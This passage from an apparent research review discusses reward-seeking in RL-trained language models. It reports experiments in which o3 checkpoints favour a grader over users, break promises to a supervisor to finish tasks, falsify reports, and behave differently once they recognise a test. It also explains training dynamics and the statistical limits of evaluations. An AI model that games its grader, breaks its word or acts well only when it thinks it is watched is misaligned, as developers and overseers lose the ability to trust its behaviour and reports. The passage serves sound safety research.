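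The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The documents covered harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with each of the other three authorities. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the increase came simply from later checkpoints absorbing the documents better. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

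A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete the task only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises, documents say the grader rewards completion | Broken promises, documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% rate is close to the late checkpoint's rate before any documents, so the documents about task completion did not create the behaviour. The 9% rate means that most of the late checkpoint's promise-breaking depended on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a task about falsifying reports.

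To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known authority. The method usually identified that authority. The exception was the version trained to please users, which on average leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the original model already favoured the grader. In models that others had trained to hack their rewards, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

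In this run, checkpoints with more RL were more sensitive to the grader. The results do not show how often the released o3, or any other model in use, acts for the sake of reward, because the checkpoints had no safety training, the fine-tuning taught them deliberately false claims, and the tasks were mostly about code. The pattern may not hold in every run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026, on LessWrong) reported that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with checkable rewards. The two runs differ in many ways, so comparing them does not reveal which feature of the o3 run mattered.

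Reward-seeking would be harder to train away than the mistake in CoinRun. Moving the coin during training makes an agent that always runs to the right lose reward. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns full reward on any new training task, so adding tasks may not distinguish it from a model that does what the developer intends.

### How training spreads traits that it does not reward

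Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, an early mathematical account of why such traits become more common during RL. It expresses the training pressures on a trait as measurable quantities, so researchers can test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about them.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related tool, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, suppose training reweights a model's answers in proportion to their reward $r$, and let $z$ be 1 for answers with some trait and 0 for the rest. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

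$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar r}.$$

For example, half of the answers might be good, with a reward of 1, and half bad, with a reward of 0. A flattering tone appears in 60% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. The covariance between tone and reward is 0.05, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%, even though the reward doesn't depend on tone. The share then stays at 60%, because all remaining answers earn the same reward, which makes the covariance zero. In the paper's simulation, where rewards depended only on an answer's quality, traits positively correlated with quality became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

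Even when two methods earn the same reward, RL can change how often a model uses one relative to the other. Suppose a model gives a right answer by method A 40% of the time, a right answer by method B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Multiplying the probability of all rewarded answers by the same factor would keep A four times as common as B. With one score per answer, the ordinary policy gradient instead adjusts each score in proportion to how often the model already gives that answer. With small steps, A is about 30 times as common as B by the time the model is right 99% of the time. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect. The effect makes the model's tendencies before RL important.

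Varied training may favour reward-seeking. A habit that works in only one environment is reinforced only there, while reasoning about the grader can earn reward in all of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse environments allowed reward-seeking to dominate after training even if it started out rarer. For large models this is a hypothesis. If it holds, preventing shortcuts would conflict with preventing reward-seeking, because the usual remedy for shortcuts is more varied training.

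All these calculations predict how common a measured trait will become during training. A developer still has to find out what the model does when the grader is absent.

### When the model recognises the test

Testing a model may not show which rule it has learned, because the test may contain cues that affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which a model identified the conflict between grader and user, reasoned that it was in a test, and chose the user's preference because a grader would reward that. Like the background classifier, the model looked right because it relied on a cue in the test. Partly to avoid this, the researchers taught preferences through documents instead of stating them in the prompt.

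If a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, the two are different distributions, and the difference can affect its behaviour. In the worst case, their total variation distance is 1, and a perfect test record guarantees nothing about ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on similar prompts is at most 0.3%. But if the model classified 960 of the prompts as tests, only the other 40 are direct evidence about its behaviour on prompts it does not classify as tests, and the upper bound on its failure rate for those prompts rises to 7.2%. This bound also assumes that the 40 prompts otherwise resemble those in ordinary use.

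It also assumes that researchers can identify the 40, but a model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to them. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned.
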